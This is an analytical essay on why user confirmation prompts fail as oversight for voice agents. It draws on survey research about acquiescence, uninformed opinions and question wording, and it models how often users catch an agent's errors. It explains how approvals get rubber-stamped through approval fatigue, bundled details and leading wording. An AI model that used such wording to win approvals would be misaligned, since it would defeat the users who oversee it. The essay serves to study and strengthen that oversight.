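# Why user confirmation prompts fail as oversight for voice agents

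## What a confirmation prompt does and three ways it can fail

A voice agent is an AI system that talks with a person and can carry out actions such as bookings, payments or phone calls. Before it acts, it often says what it is about to do and waits for the user to say "yes". This is called a confirmation prompt, and developers treat it as a safeguard. In the guide to its real-time speech models, OpenAI tells developers to set clear confirmation boundaries before "write actions", which change something in an outside system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes user confirmations as one tier of the human oversight that OpenAI and Amazon Web Services provide for their agents.

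The "yes" also makes the customer a supervisor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes this double role and warns that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. A confirmation prompt has that effect only when users stop wrong actions.

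Suppose a caller asks a travel company's voice agent for a flight from Denver to Boston on Tuesday morning, returning Thursday evening. The agent replies: "I have Denver to Boston on Tuesday at 7:40, coming back Friday at six in the evening, one checked bag, on a fare you can change for free, for 318 dollars. Shall I book it?" The return day is wrong, but the caller has been waiting for the price, likes it, and says "yes, great", so the agent books the Friday return.

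Slips like this have ordinary causes, such as callers correcting themselves mid-sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents on hesitant speech, gives the example of a caller who starts to book a flight, says "um" and then "make that Boston". The agent has to drop the earlier destination before it sends the booking. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. The agents completed 31–51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. Software played the callers and the agents date from early 2026, so these figures don't tell us the error rate of products on sale now, but they do show that an agent can sound fluent and still fail many of its tasks.

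*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a revisable guess about the speaker's meaning becomes stored data, a plan or a request ready to execute. A confirmation prompt comes at that boundary. The user approves a spoken sentence, but the agent then sends a structured request with fields for the date, the fare and the card, and the request may not match the sentence.

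### Explicit and implicit confirmation

"Shall I book it?" is an explicit confirmation, a direct question that the user must answer before the agent continues. An implicit confirmation repeats a detail inside the next question and treats it as correct unless the user objects. The agent in the Boston call could have asked, "And for your flight home on Friday, window or aisle?" A caller who answers "aisle" has accepted Friday without being asked about it. The technique is decades old. *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* describes a travel system that confirmed the departure and arrival cities by asking what time the caller wanted to leave.

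Designers choose between implicit and explicit confirmation mostly by how serious a mistake would be. In *Designing SpeechActs*, Yankelovich, Levow and Marx (1995) of Sun Microsystems used implicit confirmation for commands that only fetched information and explicit confirmation for commands that destroyed data or set future events in motion. Google's *Confirmations*, a set of design rules for its Assistant, similarly ranks implicit confirmation as common and explicit confirmation as rare. It reserves explicit questions about actions for those that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or completing a transaction. *Requesting confirmation*, from the speech software company Nuance, warns that with implicit confirmation the user may miss an error, or may notice it but feel unsure how to correct it or reluctant to do so.

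Explicit questions are scarce because they take time. Nuance says unnecessary ones can double the length of a call, and advises designers to collect related items and confirm them together. This spares the caller's patience but makes them less likely to catch an error. In the Boston call, a single "yes" covers eight details: the route, two days, two times, a bag, a fare rule and a price.

### What speech changes

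On a screen, the caller could scan those eight details, stop at Friday and check a calendar. A listener has to take the words in the order and at the speed the agent speaks them, a property that O'Reilly's *The Three Core Characteristics of the VUI* (a chapter on voice user interfaces) calls "time linearity". Spoken words also don't stay available to check, and Yankelovich and colleagues describe speech as easy to miss and forget. By the time the Boston caller hears the price, several seconds have passed since the agent said "Friday", and the caller has to rely on memory to compare it with the Thursday they asked for.

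A spoken confirmation prompt can also pressure users to answer before they have checked the details. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) cites earlier research that found people answer one another after about 200–300 milliseconds on average across languages, which is too short to check a calendar. Long pauses feel awkward, and Yankelovich and colleagues observed that users of a speech interface feel a need to respond quickly, while users of a screen can take time to think. Software can add to this pressure. OpenAI offers developers an optional timeout for settings such as phone calls, after which the model prompts a silent user to continue. The agent may therefore interrupt a caller who has gone quiet to look something up.

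The Sun team also tried to reproduce the screen's OK/Cancel box in speech. Their prototype, SpeechActs, let people handle email and calendars by telephone, and 14 people tested it, including three of its developers. Before sending a message, the system would announce, "Your message is being sent to Matt Marx. Okay?" Only a few users answered the question. Some seemed confused, and others ignored it and gave their next command, such as "Read the next message." The speech recogniser was poor, but people behaved this way even when it had understood them. Unlike a box on a screen, a spoken question doesn't stop users from doing something else before they answer. The designers removed most of these prompts and usually accepted a new command as an answer to those they kept. Today's language models would parse such a reply far better, but they would still have to infer whether the speaker had approved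 the message or moved on without answering.

### Why a wrong action gets a "yes"

The Boston caller knew the right day, but a caller may not know the fare rules. If the agent gets both days right but chooses a fare that costs 99 dollars per change instead of one with free changes, careful listening won't reveal the error. The rule is in the airline's terms, and the agent is the caller's only source for it during the call. Account settings pose the same problem. Suppose a phone company's agent says, "I'll switch off automatic renewal, and you'll keep your current price until March. Okay?" The customer knows whether they asked to stop the renewal, but whether that also ends the discount depends on a contract they may have last seen two years ago.

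So the same person may be able to judge one detail on a call but not the next. A prompt can also hide a detail that the user would have known. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the values the agent fills in. If the agent asks only "Shall I book your Boston trip?", a caller who knows the correct return day cannot tell whether the agent has it wrong.

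A user who has the knowledge may still not check. In interviews and other formative work with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users are often unaware of their lapses in overseeing an AI agent, so "please check carefully" is a weak instruction. Repetition probably makes this worse. In responses to a US government consultation, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and start to approve without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. For the same reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approval as a preference. A lasting written record doesn't solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues,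 2026), people who were shown a written trace of a computer-using agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

Finally, the caller may notice "Friday", slightly doubt it, and say "yes" anyway. Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for a tendency to agree regardless of a question's content. Conversation also favors agreement. Bögels and colleagues cite a study of ten languages in which people confirmed something faster, on average, than they denied it, with a significant difference in seven. In their own experiment, 32 Dutch speakers heard fragments of real phone calls in which one person made a request, offer, proposal or invitation. The researchers had spliced in a "yes" or "no" after either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. Compared with a quick "yes", a quick "no" produced a brain response typical of unexpected words, but this difference disappeared after the longer gap. Listeners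 expect an immediate answer to be positive.

It is uncertain how far this pushes anyone towards a wrong "yes". *The effects of processing and sequence organization*, a study of recorded conversations, found that negative answers were only 55 milliseconds slower on average, and described the effect as very small. The conversations were also between people. Correcting a booking system is less of a social act than refusing a friend's invitation, and some callers will readily contradict a machine.

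The causes are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A shorter prompt that stresses the return day may help an inattentive caller, and an open question ("Which day are you coming back?") can't be answered with a simple "yes", but callers won't learn the fare rule from either one.

### The arithmetic of approval

Write e for the error rate, the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong proposals that the user refuses or corrects. The false refusal rate, f, is the share of correct proposals that the user refuses. Users let 1 − c of the wrong proposals through, so the share of all proposals that are wrong and still go ahead is e(1 − c). They also approve 1 − f of the correct ones, which make up 1 − e of the total. Adding the two gives the approval rate:

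approval rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)

If an agent gets 3% of bookings wrong, 30 of every 1,000 it proposes contain an error. The reviewers below are invented.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate | Wrong bookings made per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0 |
| Catches half | 50% | 1.5% | 97% | 15 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% | 29 |
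| Refuses only correct bookings | 0% | 3.1% | 97% | 30 |
| Says "yes" to everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30 |

If 30 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. A reviewer who pays no attention and refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate, so that rate alone cannot show that oversight works. It can sometimes show that oversight fails, if the error rate is known. Users who approve 99% of this agent's proposals refuse only 10 in 1,000, so they catch at most a third of the 30 errors.

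A high catch rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since a suspicious user can get one by refusing nearly everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell correct cases from incorrect ones separately from a general readiness to object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI models that review recommendations, and illustrates its measures with a 99% catch rate and a 58% false refusal rate. At that false refusal rate, a travel customer would turn down about 563 of the 970 correct bookings, though people would stop using the agent well before then.

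Each reason for a wrong "yes" lowers the catch rate, c, and their effects multiply. Suppose a caller knows enough to judge half of the wrong proposals, checks 60% of those, and reports 90% of the errors they find. Ignoring lucky refusals, c is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27%, so about 22 of the 30 wrong bookings go through. If the caller always paid attention and never stayed quiet out of politeness, c would rise to 50%, and only more knowledge could raise it further.

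The value of c may also change as the agent improves. People who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more only because the targets were rare. If something similar holds for spoken bookings, halving the agent's error rate will not halve the number of wrong bookings made. It might not hold, because the effect depends heavily on feedback. It shrank or vanished in several experiments that gave people none, and a caller may not learn about a wrong return day until much later.

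A company can read its approval rate from its logs, but to find c and f, someone has to know which proposals were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spent and individual cases, because many corrections do not by themselves amount to good oversight. Planted errors offer a more direct measure. Airport X-ray machines insert fake threat images into real scans, which *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes as a way to help screeners detect the rare real threats. A travel company could likewise have its agent occasionally propose the wrong day and block the booking if the caller agrees, though it would have to explain the errors to callers who noticed them.

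## Telephone surveys: the tendency to agree

A caller who approves a planted error may have missed it, or may have noticed it and said "yes" anyway. Survey researchers have decades of data on the second possibility. In a telephone interview, as in a confirmation call, a person hears a statement and accepts or rejects it. The tendency to agree is hard to isolate in surveys, though, because a person who agrees may simply hold that opinion.

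### Separating agreement from opinion

Pollsters can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by comparing answers to opposite statements. Suppose a pollster reads "Phone companies should be free to renew contracts automatically" to a random half of a sample, and "Phone companies should not be free to renew contracts automatically" to the other half. Random assignment makes the two halves similar in their opinions, so if everybody answered according to their opinions, the percentages agreeing in each half would add up to about 100%. If 64% agree with the first statement and 46% with the second, the total is 110%, and the extra 10 points are due to acquiescence.

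To see why, let a be the share of people who agree with anything, and p the share of everyone else who favor automatic renewal. Then:

agree with the statement = a + (1 − a)p

agree with its opposite = a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

The two agreement rates add up to 1 + a. In the example, a is 10% and p is 60%, so the first statement alone overstates support for automatic renewal by four percentage points.

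The method's sum gives only the balance between people who accept everything and people who reject everything, because the two groups cancel out. The method also works only if the statements are true opposites. In *The Role of the Interviewer in Producing Mode Effects*, Hope, Campanelli and colleagues (2022) read opposing statements to the same people and counted those who agreed with both sides. Among telephone respondents, 4% agreed both that their neighbourhood had more run-down properties than others and that it had more well-kept ones. The figure was 53% for statements about preparing for a big financial decision, but these included "I would do a lot of research" and "I would rarely read all the small print". Many people do both, so much of that 53% is probably not acquiescence.

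A company that plants errors in its confirmation prompts could calculate the same sum. Callers approve 1 − f of the correct proposals and 1 − c of the wrong ones, so the two shares exceed 100% by 1 − c − f. If callers approve 98% of correct bookings and 40% of those with planted errors, the excess is 38 points. The company couldn't attribute all of the excess to acquiescence, because it includes callers who never heard the word "Friday".

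Most comparisons of telephone and face-to-face interviews use a cruder measure, the share of questions a person answers with "agree" or "yes". That share reflects both acquiescence and real opinion, so it is useful only for comparing groups whose opinions should be the same.

### Politeness, deference or saving effort

Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* that respondents may agree because they see a positive answer as more courteous and as a way to keep the conversation running smoothly. Hope and colleagues list a related explanation, deference to the interviewer, along with others that include vague statements and the fear of looking ignorant, which leads people to pick whatever answer seems safe.

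The main alternative to these social explanations is satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the right one. A careful respondent has to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgement and report it. According to the psychologist Jon Krosnick's theory, people skimp on these steps more when the task is hard, and less when they are able and motivated. Agreeing is an easy way to skimp. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one account of why, in which people automatically accept a statement as they take it in and have to reconsider it to reject it. A tired or distracted listener may not get that far.

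If people agree out of politeness or deference, they should agree more with an interviewer than with a web form. Satisficing should instead produce more agreement when people are hurried, distracted or find the questions hard. Hope and colleagues cite a systematic review that counted eight studies in favor of treating acquiescence as a sign of satisficing and six against. The cause affects how much of this research applies to voice agents, because callers may feel little need to be polite to software but can be just as tired or distracted when they talk to it.

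### Telephone against face to face

Jordan, Marcus and Reeder reported in 1980 that people acquiesced more by telephone than face to face. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services* reviews this result along with one by the survey methodologist Edith de Leeuw, who found no difference in acquiescence between mail, telephone and face-to-face surveys. In the 1980 study, the face-to-face interviewers showed people cards listing the possible answers, which the telephone interviewers could not do, so the cards might explain the difference.

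Holbrook, Green and Krosnick (2003), in *Telephone Versus Face-to-Face Interviewing of National Probability Samples With Long Questionnaires*, reviewed 48 earlier studies and found none that had compared signs of satisficing on identical questions in telephone and face-to-face interviews. They then analysed three American experiments, from 1976, 1982 and 2000, in which separate national samples answered nearly identical questionnaires by telephone or in person. The 1982 experiment covered 998 people by telephone and 1,418 in person, and the 2000 experiment covered 801 by telephone and 1,006 in person.

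They looked for three signs of satisficing: choosing "no opinion" when the question offered it, giving the same rating to one item after another, and answering "agree" or "yes". The agreement measure used up to three statements in 1976 and at least eight questions in 2000, such as whether George W. Bush or Al Gore had ever made the respondent feel hopeful or afraid. The figures below adjust for differences in age, education, income and other characteristics between the samples.

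| Sign of satisficing | Year | Face to face | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "no opinion" | 1976 | 62% | 69% |
| Chose "no opinion" | 1982 | 17% | 24% |
| Chose "no opinion" | 2000 | 11% | 19% |
| Repeated the same rating (index from 0 to 1) | 1976 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Repeated the same rating (index from 0 to 1) | 1982 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Answered "agree" or "yes" | 1976 | 33% | 37% |
| Answered "agree" or "yes" | 2000 | 31% | 33% |

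(The 1976 "no opinion" figures are so high because they come from a single question that openly invited people to say they had none.)

Every difference in the table is statistically significant and in the same direction, but the effect on agreement is small, at two to four points. Interviewing by telephone had a larger effect on how often people declined to give an opinion, especially people with little schooling. In the 1982 interviews run by the University of Michigan, the share answering "no opinion" rose from 32% face to face to 53% by telephone among people who had not finished high school, and from 14% to 19% among everyone else. Agreement differed less clearly by education. In 2000 it was three points higher by telephone among less educated respondents, who made up over two-thirds of the sample, and a statistically insignificant one point higher among the rest. In 1976 the difference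 was not significant in either group alone. When Holbrook and colleagues pooled all their measures of satisficing, the greater effect on less educated people was reliable.

The researchers suspected that telephone respondents were distracted, felt rushed, and lacked the nods and glances that keep people engaged in person. Some of their data fit this. In 2000 the telephone interviews averaged 65 minutes and the face-to-face interviews 71, yet 9% of telephone respondents complained about the length, compared with 1% face to face. Interviewers also rated telephone respondents as less interested and less cooperative. But the two kinds of survey differed in several ways, including how the researchers found their respondents, so the data can't show which difference was responsible.

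Roberts, Jäckle and Lynn, in *Causes of Mode Effects*, tried to separate two of those differences: hearing the answer options instead of seeing them, and talking to an interviewer who isn't in the room. In Budapest in 2005, interviewers questioned 515 people face to face with cards showing the options, 518 face to face without cards, and 887 by telephone. The first two groups differed only in whether they had cards. The second and third groups both had to listen to the options, but only the second had the interviewer in the room.

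Hearing the options made no difference to agreement, as the two face-to-face groups differed by only a tenth of a point. The interviewer's absence mainly affected socially desirable answers, meaning ones that put the respondent in a good light. Telephone respondents gave these answers 3.5 points more often than people who met the interviewer and saw no cards. They also agreed with statements 2.8 points less often, the reverse of the American result.

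That reversal is fragile. Roberts and Jäckle (2012), in a working paper also titled *Causes of Mode Effects*, reanalysed the experiment using only landline calls and allowing for similarities among people who had the same interviewer. The difference in agreement was no longer significant. The measure also counted "agree" but left out "agree strongly". For the statement that people should always obey the law, telephone respondents were about 12 points less likely to choose "agree" but about 17 points more likely to choose "agree strongly". Combining the two options reduces the average gap across all six statements to less than half a point. On this evidence, the telephone did not change agreement in Budapest.

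Both sets of results may be right. The American interviews of 2000 lasted over an hour, while the Budapest questionnaire was short and varied. Only about a third of the people sampled in Budapest took part, and they may have been unusually willing. A call to book a flight is closer in length to the Budapest interview, so it is unlikely to cause the fatigue that may have built up over the American interviews.

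In 2009, Hope and colleagues added a web survey to the comparison, putting the same questions to 945 British internet users by telephone, face to face or online. The telephone and web groups differed significantly on only two of eight uncontroversial statements, and telephone respondents agreed more with both. For example, 43% of telephone respondents agreed that they would rarely read all the small print before a financial decision, compared with 35% face to face and 29% online. This counts against satisficing as the main cause, because web respondents had nobody to keep them on task and so should have agreed more often. They seem to have taken a different shortcut, choosing the middle option ("neither agree nor disagree") more often on several questions. A spoken confirmation prompt has no middle option, so a caller who doesn't want to think about it has to say "yes" or "no", and saying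 "yes" gets the call finished.

### Who agrees most

*Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, notes that acquiescence is more common among older people and people with less education. It also cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. In the United States, several studies have found more acquiescence among Latino respondents than among non-Latino white respondents. Some researchers attribute this difference to a cultural value placed on being agreeable.

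These differences don't appear everywhere. Roberts and Jäckle ran 24 tests of whether the telephone had a stronger effect on older or less educated people in Budapest, and only one was significant. Conrad and colleagues expected Latino respondents to agree more but found that Cuban Americans agreed less than non-Latino whites, though their sample included only ten non-Latino whites. Education is a more dependable predictor of agreement, including in their data. A voice agent's average catch rate could therefore hide a much lower rate among some of its users. A company that tests its prompts on its own staff or on university students would probably get too favorable a result.

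### Interviewers who explain the question

A standardised interviewer reads every question exactly as written and adds as little as possible, while a conversational interviewer also explains what the question means. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) note in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* that conversational interviewing makes answers more accurate.

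Davis, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *An ounce of prevention*, tested whether conversational interviewing reduces acquiescence. They randomly assigned 891 Latino telephone respondents to a standardised or a conversational interview, and to answer scales that either ran from "disagree" to "agree" or avoided the language of agreement. The conversational interviews produced less acquiescence. The choice of scale made no difference, even though survey researchers widely blame agree/disagree questions for the problem. In a subset of recordings, the conversational interviewers had explained questions even when respondents showed no sign of confusion, and had helped them fit their answers to the options. The researchers concluded that some of the acquiescence came from difficulty with the questions, which a helpful interviewer could relieve.

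A voice agent could similarly explain, before asking for a "yes", that the cheaper fare carries a 99-dollar fee for each change, without waiting for the caller to sound puzzled. But a survey interviewer knows what the question is supposed to mean, while an agent may have recorded the caller's request incorrectly. If it recorded "Friday" instead of "Thursday", it would clearly explain the Friday flight without flagging the error. Explanation can help callers understand a proposal, but they still have to compare it with what they asked for.

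### From opinions to the caller's own request

A survey respondent usually hears a stranger's statement on a subject they may not care about, and nothing happens to them if they agree with it by mistake. The Boston caller is confirming their own request and will bear the consequences of any error. Both differences should make a careless "yes" less common, so it would be wrong to assume that callers agree as readily as survey respondents do.

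The two to four points in Holbrook and colleagues' data could also understate the problem, because they measure only the difference between telephone and face-to-face interviews. They leave out any acquiescence common to both, which could be much larger.

Conrad and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a confirmation prompt, because interviewers asked people about their own meaning. The researchers analysed 67 face-to-face interviews in Chicago, in English or Spanish, about a draft health questionnaire. After a respondent answered a question, the interviewer asked how they had understood it. One question was about how important it is to judge people by their own actions and not by those of their relatives. In one version of the interview, the follow-up was "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?", and in the other it was "who were you picturing doing the judging?" The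 researchers deliberately chose unlikely interpretations for the yes/no version.

People who heard the yes/no follow-ups accepted the unlikely interpretation, fully or in part, 45% of the time, while people who heard the open follow-ups mentioned it 23% of the time. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so about the same share of each group should have understood the questions that way.

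These figures give a rough catch rate if we assume that the open questions found every case in which someone held the unlikely interpretation, and that all of those people would also have said "yes" to it. In every 100 follow-ups, 23 would then have proposed an interpretation the person held and 77 one they did not. People accepted 22 of those 77, or 29%, so they caught the other 71%. If travel callers did the same, about nine of the 30 wrong bookings in every 1,000 would go through. The rate differed widely by education. Respondents without a bachelor's degree accepted the unlikely interpretation 53% of the time when asked directly and mentioned it 21% of the time when asked openly, compared with 31% and 26% for those with a degree. By the same reasoning, the first group wrongly accepted about 41% of the interpretations they did not hold, and the second about 7%.

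This study is small, and the estimate depends on its assumptions. Some respondents may have held the unlikely interpretation and not thought to mention it, in which case fewer of the "yes" answers were false. Respondents also had nothing to lose by accepting that interpretation, and it is harder to be sure what you were picturing a moment ago than which day you want to fly home. I expect callers to do much better than 71% on a return day, provided they hear it.

 

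But many requests are less definite than a day of the week. A caller who asks for "a cheap flight that isn't too early" may not have decided whether 7:40 is too early, or whether a fare with high change fees still counts as cheap. When the agent proposes an answer, the caller has to judge whether it matches a preference they haven't fully formed, much as Conrad and colleagues' respondents had to judge an interpretation they had probably never considered. An open question ("What's the earliest you'd want to leave?") makes callers work out their own answer before they hear the agent's.

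Confirmation calls also add a pressure to agree, because saying "no" takes more effort than it does in most surveys. A survey respondent can say "no" as quickly as "yes", and the interviewer moves on either way. A caller who says "no" to a booking has to explain what is wrong, wait while the agent searches again, and listen to another list of details. Survey data can't show how many people would let a small error pass to avoid that.

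Hesitation in a caller's "yes" may help a voice agent spot unreliable answers. Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises a 2012 study in which hesitant answers to survey questions were less reliable than fluent ones, both by telephone and face to face. The researchers judged reliability by whether people changed their answers later in the interview or on a questionnaire afterwards. A voice agent that hears "um, yeah, I think so" could ask which day the caller is coming back before it books anything. It would still miss the caller who likes the price and says "yes, great" without a pause.

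## Question-wording experiments: answers from people who do not know

A fluent "yes" can also come from someone who has no idea whether the proposal is right. Ordinary surveys don't identify these people, because researchers rarely know how much a respondent knows. In an experiment published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati avoided this problem by asking about a law they had made up, so no opinion on it could rest on knowledge.

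### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Interviewers told people in the Cincinnati area that "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed", as quoted in Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*, and asked whether they agreed. The Act was fictitious, but *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research on empty survey answers, reports that 33% took a side. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got a similar result from a national sample, in which 26–31% offered opinions on two real but very obscure pieces of legislation.

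Others have since repeated the experiment. In 1995 the *Washington Post* reused Bishop's invented act, adding that President Clinton wanted it repealed. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith (2010, *Fictitious issues revisited*) had interviewers ask people face to face about a "Monetary Control Bill" or an "Agricultural Trade Bill" that Parliament was supposedly considering. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports a British YouGov poll that also used Bishop's act.

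| Survey | What people heard about | Gave an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati, published 1980 | Public Affairs Act | 33% |
| Cincinnati, published 1980 | Public Affairs Act, after an offer of "no opinion" | about 10% |
| United States, 1995 | Public Affairs Act, which Clinton wants repealed | 43% |
| Britain, 2006 | Monetary Control Bill | 15% |
| Britain, 2006 | Agricultural Trade Bill | 11% |
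| Britain, YouGov | Public Affairs Act | 18% |

Only the two Cincinnati figures can be fairly compared, because the other surveys differ in several ways at once. The British interviewers in 2006 showed people a card with a neutral middle answer, and between a fifth and a quarter chose it, which may be why the British figures look low. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of these people chose it to avoid admitting they did not know.

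Most people who gave an opinion worked out what the law was probably about and then judged that. In Smith's reconstruction, Americans who supported the real Monetary Control Act favored fighting inflation and thought the name suggested a law against it. The act actually dealt with bank regulation. In Britain, Labour supporters were significantly more likely to back the invented Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because it made them think of aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were in the news. When the *Post* mentioned Clinton, Democrats agreed with him and Republicans didn't.

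People who know nothing about a proposal don't automatically approve it. Opinions on the Public Affairs Act divided about evenly in Cincinnati and exactly evenly in the YouGov poll, while supporters of the Monetary Control Bill outnumbered opponents by two to one in Britain. The proposal's name and context influence their answers. Voice agents also propose things with attractive names, such as a "Flex" fare. A caller who might need to change a flight may reason as Smith's respondents did and say yes because "Flex" sounds as if it allows changes. If that fare charges 99 dollars per change, the caller has approved something they imagined, though they would feel they had checked it. This is an inference, as none of these surveys involved a purchase.

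People also have opinions on real issues without knowing the basic facts. In a Gallup poll that Smith describes, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, yet 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Not knowing a fact is a problem when the fact would have changed the answer, but sometimes it wouldn't have. Smith points out that someone who opposes minimum wages on principle can reject an increase without knowing the current rate. Likewise, a traveler who never changes flights can accept a fare without knowing the change fee.

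Confidence is a poor guide to who knows the facts. In Britain, people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the invented bills, while those who scored better on a short political quiz tended to be less likely to give one. Frequent flyers might similarly be quicker to assume they know what a fare includes.

### Making it easy to say "I don't know"

In Cincinnati, the share of people who gave an uninformed opinion fell from about a third to about a tenth when interviewers first explicitly offered them the chance to say they had none. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, repeated the experiment with three invented issues and concluded that much of the problem was pressure to answer, created by the form of the question and by how interviewers handled "don't know" responses. A voice agent can apply the same pressure.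 If a caller says "I'm not sure what that fare includes" and the agent replies "Would you like me to book it?", the caller learns that the expected answer is "yes" or "no".

Smith notes that on real issues, offering an explicit "don't know" option typically attracts an extra 20 to 25% of respondents. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 4.7% of respondents said they didn't know where they stood between liberal and conservative when interviewers didn't mention that option, compared with 22.4% when they did. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, an American online experiment, found that the option mattered mainly for people with little political information and for issues that few people care about. A fare rule fits that description better than a departure date.

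Offering a "no opinion" option may also narrow the gap between more and less educated people in how often they give an opinion. In the American experiments on invented or obscure laws, less educated respondents were more likely to give one, but Sturgis and Smith report that this difference was no longer significant once interviewers offered "no opinion". Use of such an option can still vary with education. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, re-examined an online survey about political misinformation in which people with a high school education or less answered "not sure" about 45% of the time, and people with postgraduate degrees 32%. The postgraduates may have known more, or they may have been less willing to admit that they didn't know. The researchers use this survey to warn about low-quality online samples, so the exact percentages deserve little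 weight.

"I don't know" also has more than one meaning. In the American election surveys of 1956 and 1960, between a third and two-fifths of the people who took no side were undecided, and most had no opinion. A caller who says "I'm not sure" about a 7:40 departure may not remember what they asked for, or may be wondering whether they can get up that early, so the agent has to ask which it is.

In a survey, answering "don't know" usually avoids further questions on the topic, and Smith lists wanting to finish sooner among the reasons people say it. On a booking call, "don't know" prolongs the conversation, as "no" does, so callers may say it less often than survey respondents do.

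### "Forbid" and "allow", "some" and "any"

Changing one word in a question can change people's answers even when the two versions are logically equivalent. In the best-known example, from 1940, the American pollster Donald Rugg asked some people whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and others whether it should forbid them. 62% said it should not allow them, but only 46% said it should forbid them. People hesitated to endorse "forbid" because it sounds harsher.

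The effect is much less dependable on everyday subjects. In *A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987) surveyed 724 students in Cincinnati and 338 in Mannheim, some by telephone and some on paper. For one question, they asked either whether public places such as restaurants should allow smoking or whether they should forbid it.

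| Students | Should not allow smoking | Should forbid smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati, telephone | 49% | 52% |
| Cincinnati, paper | 47% | 61% |
| Mannheim, telephone | 33% | 28% |
| Mannheim, paper | 53% | 33% |

Neither difference in the telephone surveys was statistically significant. Both differences in the paper surveys were, but they went in opposite directions, and the researchers had no explanation. Reversing the verb therefore seems to have no predictable effect on answers to a concrete question like this. A departure date is even more concrete, so an agent that asks "Is anything wrong with that date?" instead of "Is that date right?" would probably gain little from the reversal itself.

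But the word "anything" in that question may do some harm. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care*, studied 20 American family doctors and 224 of their patients. Before the visit, patients wrote down everything they wanted to discuss, so the researchers knew which concerns never came up. Some doctors then asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to address, and others asked whether there was "anything else". Compared with visits in which doctors followed their usual practice, asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of the unmet concerns, while asking about "anything else" made no statistically significant difference. In English, "any" is common in negative sentences ("I don't have any"), and it seems to lead people towards a "no".

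This experiment resembles a confirmation call in that the patients knew what was on their list but kept quiet when the wording made that easy. An agent that reads back a booking and asks "Anything you'd like to change?" is using the weaker wording, and "Is there something you'd like to change?" might bring out more corrections. However, nobody in the experiment was correcting a mistake, and patients want a doctor's attention for their concerns, whereas callers don't want another round of questions.

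### The order in which people hear things

Listeners can't see a whole list at once, so the last option they hear may have an advantage. The Cincinnati and Mannheim students were asked whether to build more nuclear power plants, close them all, or keep running the existing ones. By telephone, both groups chose to keep the existing plants more often when that option came last instead of second. In Mannheim the gap was 15 percentage points, close to statistical significance in a small sample. On paper, the order made no significant difference in either city. A similar question about divorce law showed no effect of order even by telephone.

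For questions with only two options, the advantage of coming last is a weaker basis for a design rule. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) examined a large collection of telephone experiments and found that people chose an option more often when it came second in only a minority of the questions. The effect was more common when the question was hard to understand. Order probably matters little in an easy question like "Tuesday or Thursday?" It may matter more in "The fare with a 99-dollar change fee, or the one with free changes that you can't refund?", because a caller may pick whichever fare they can still remember.

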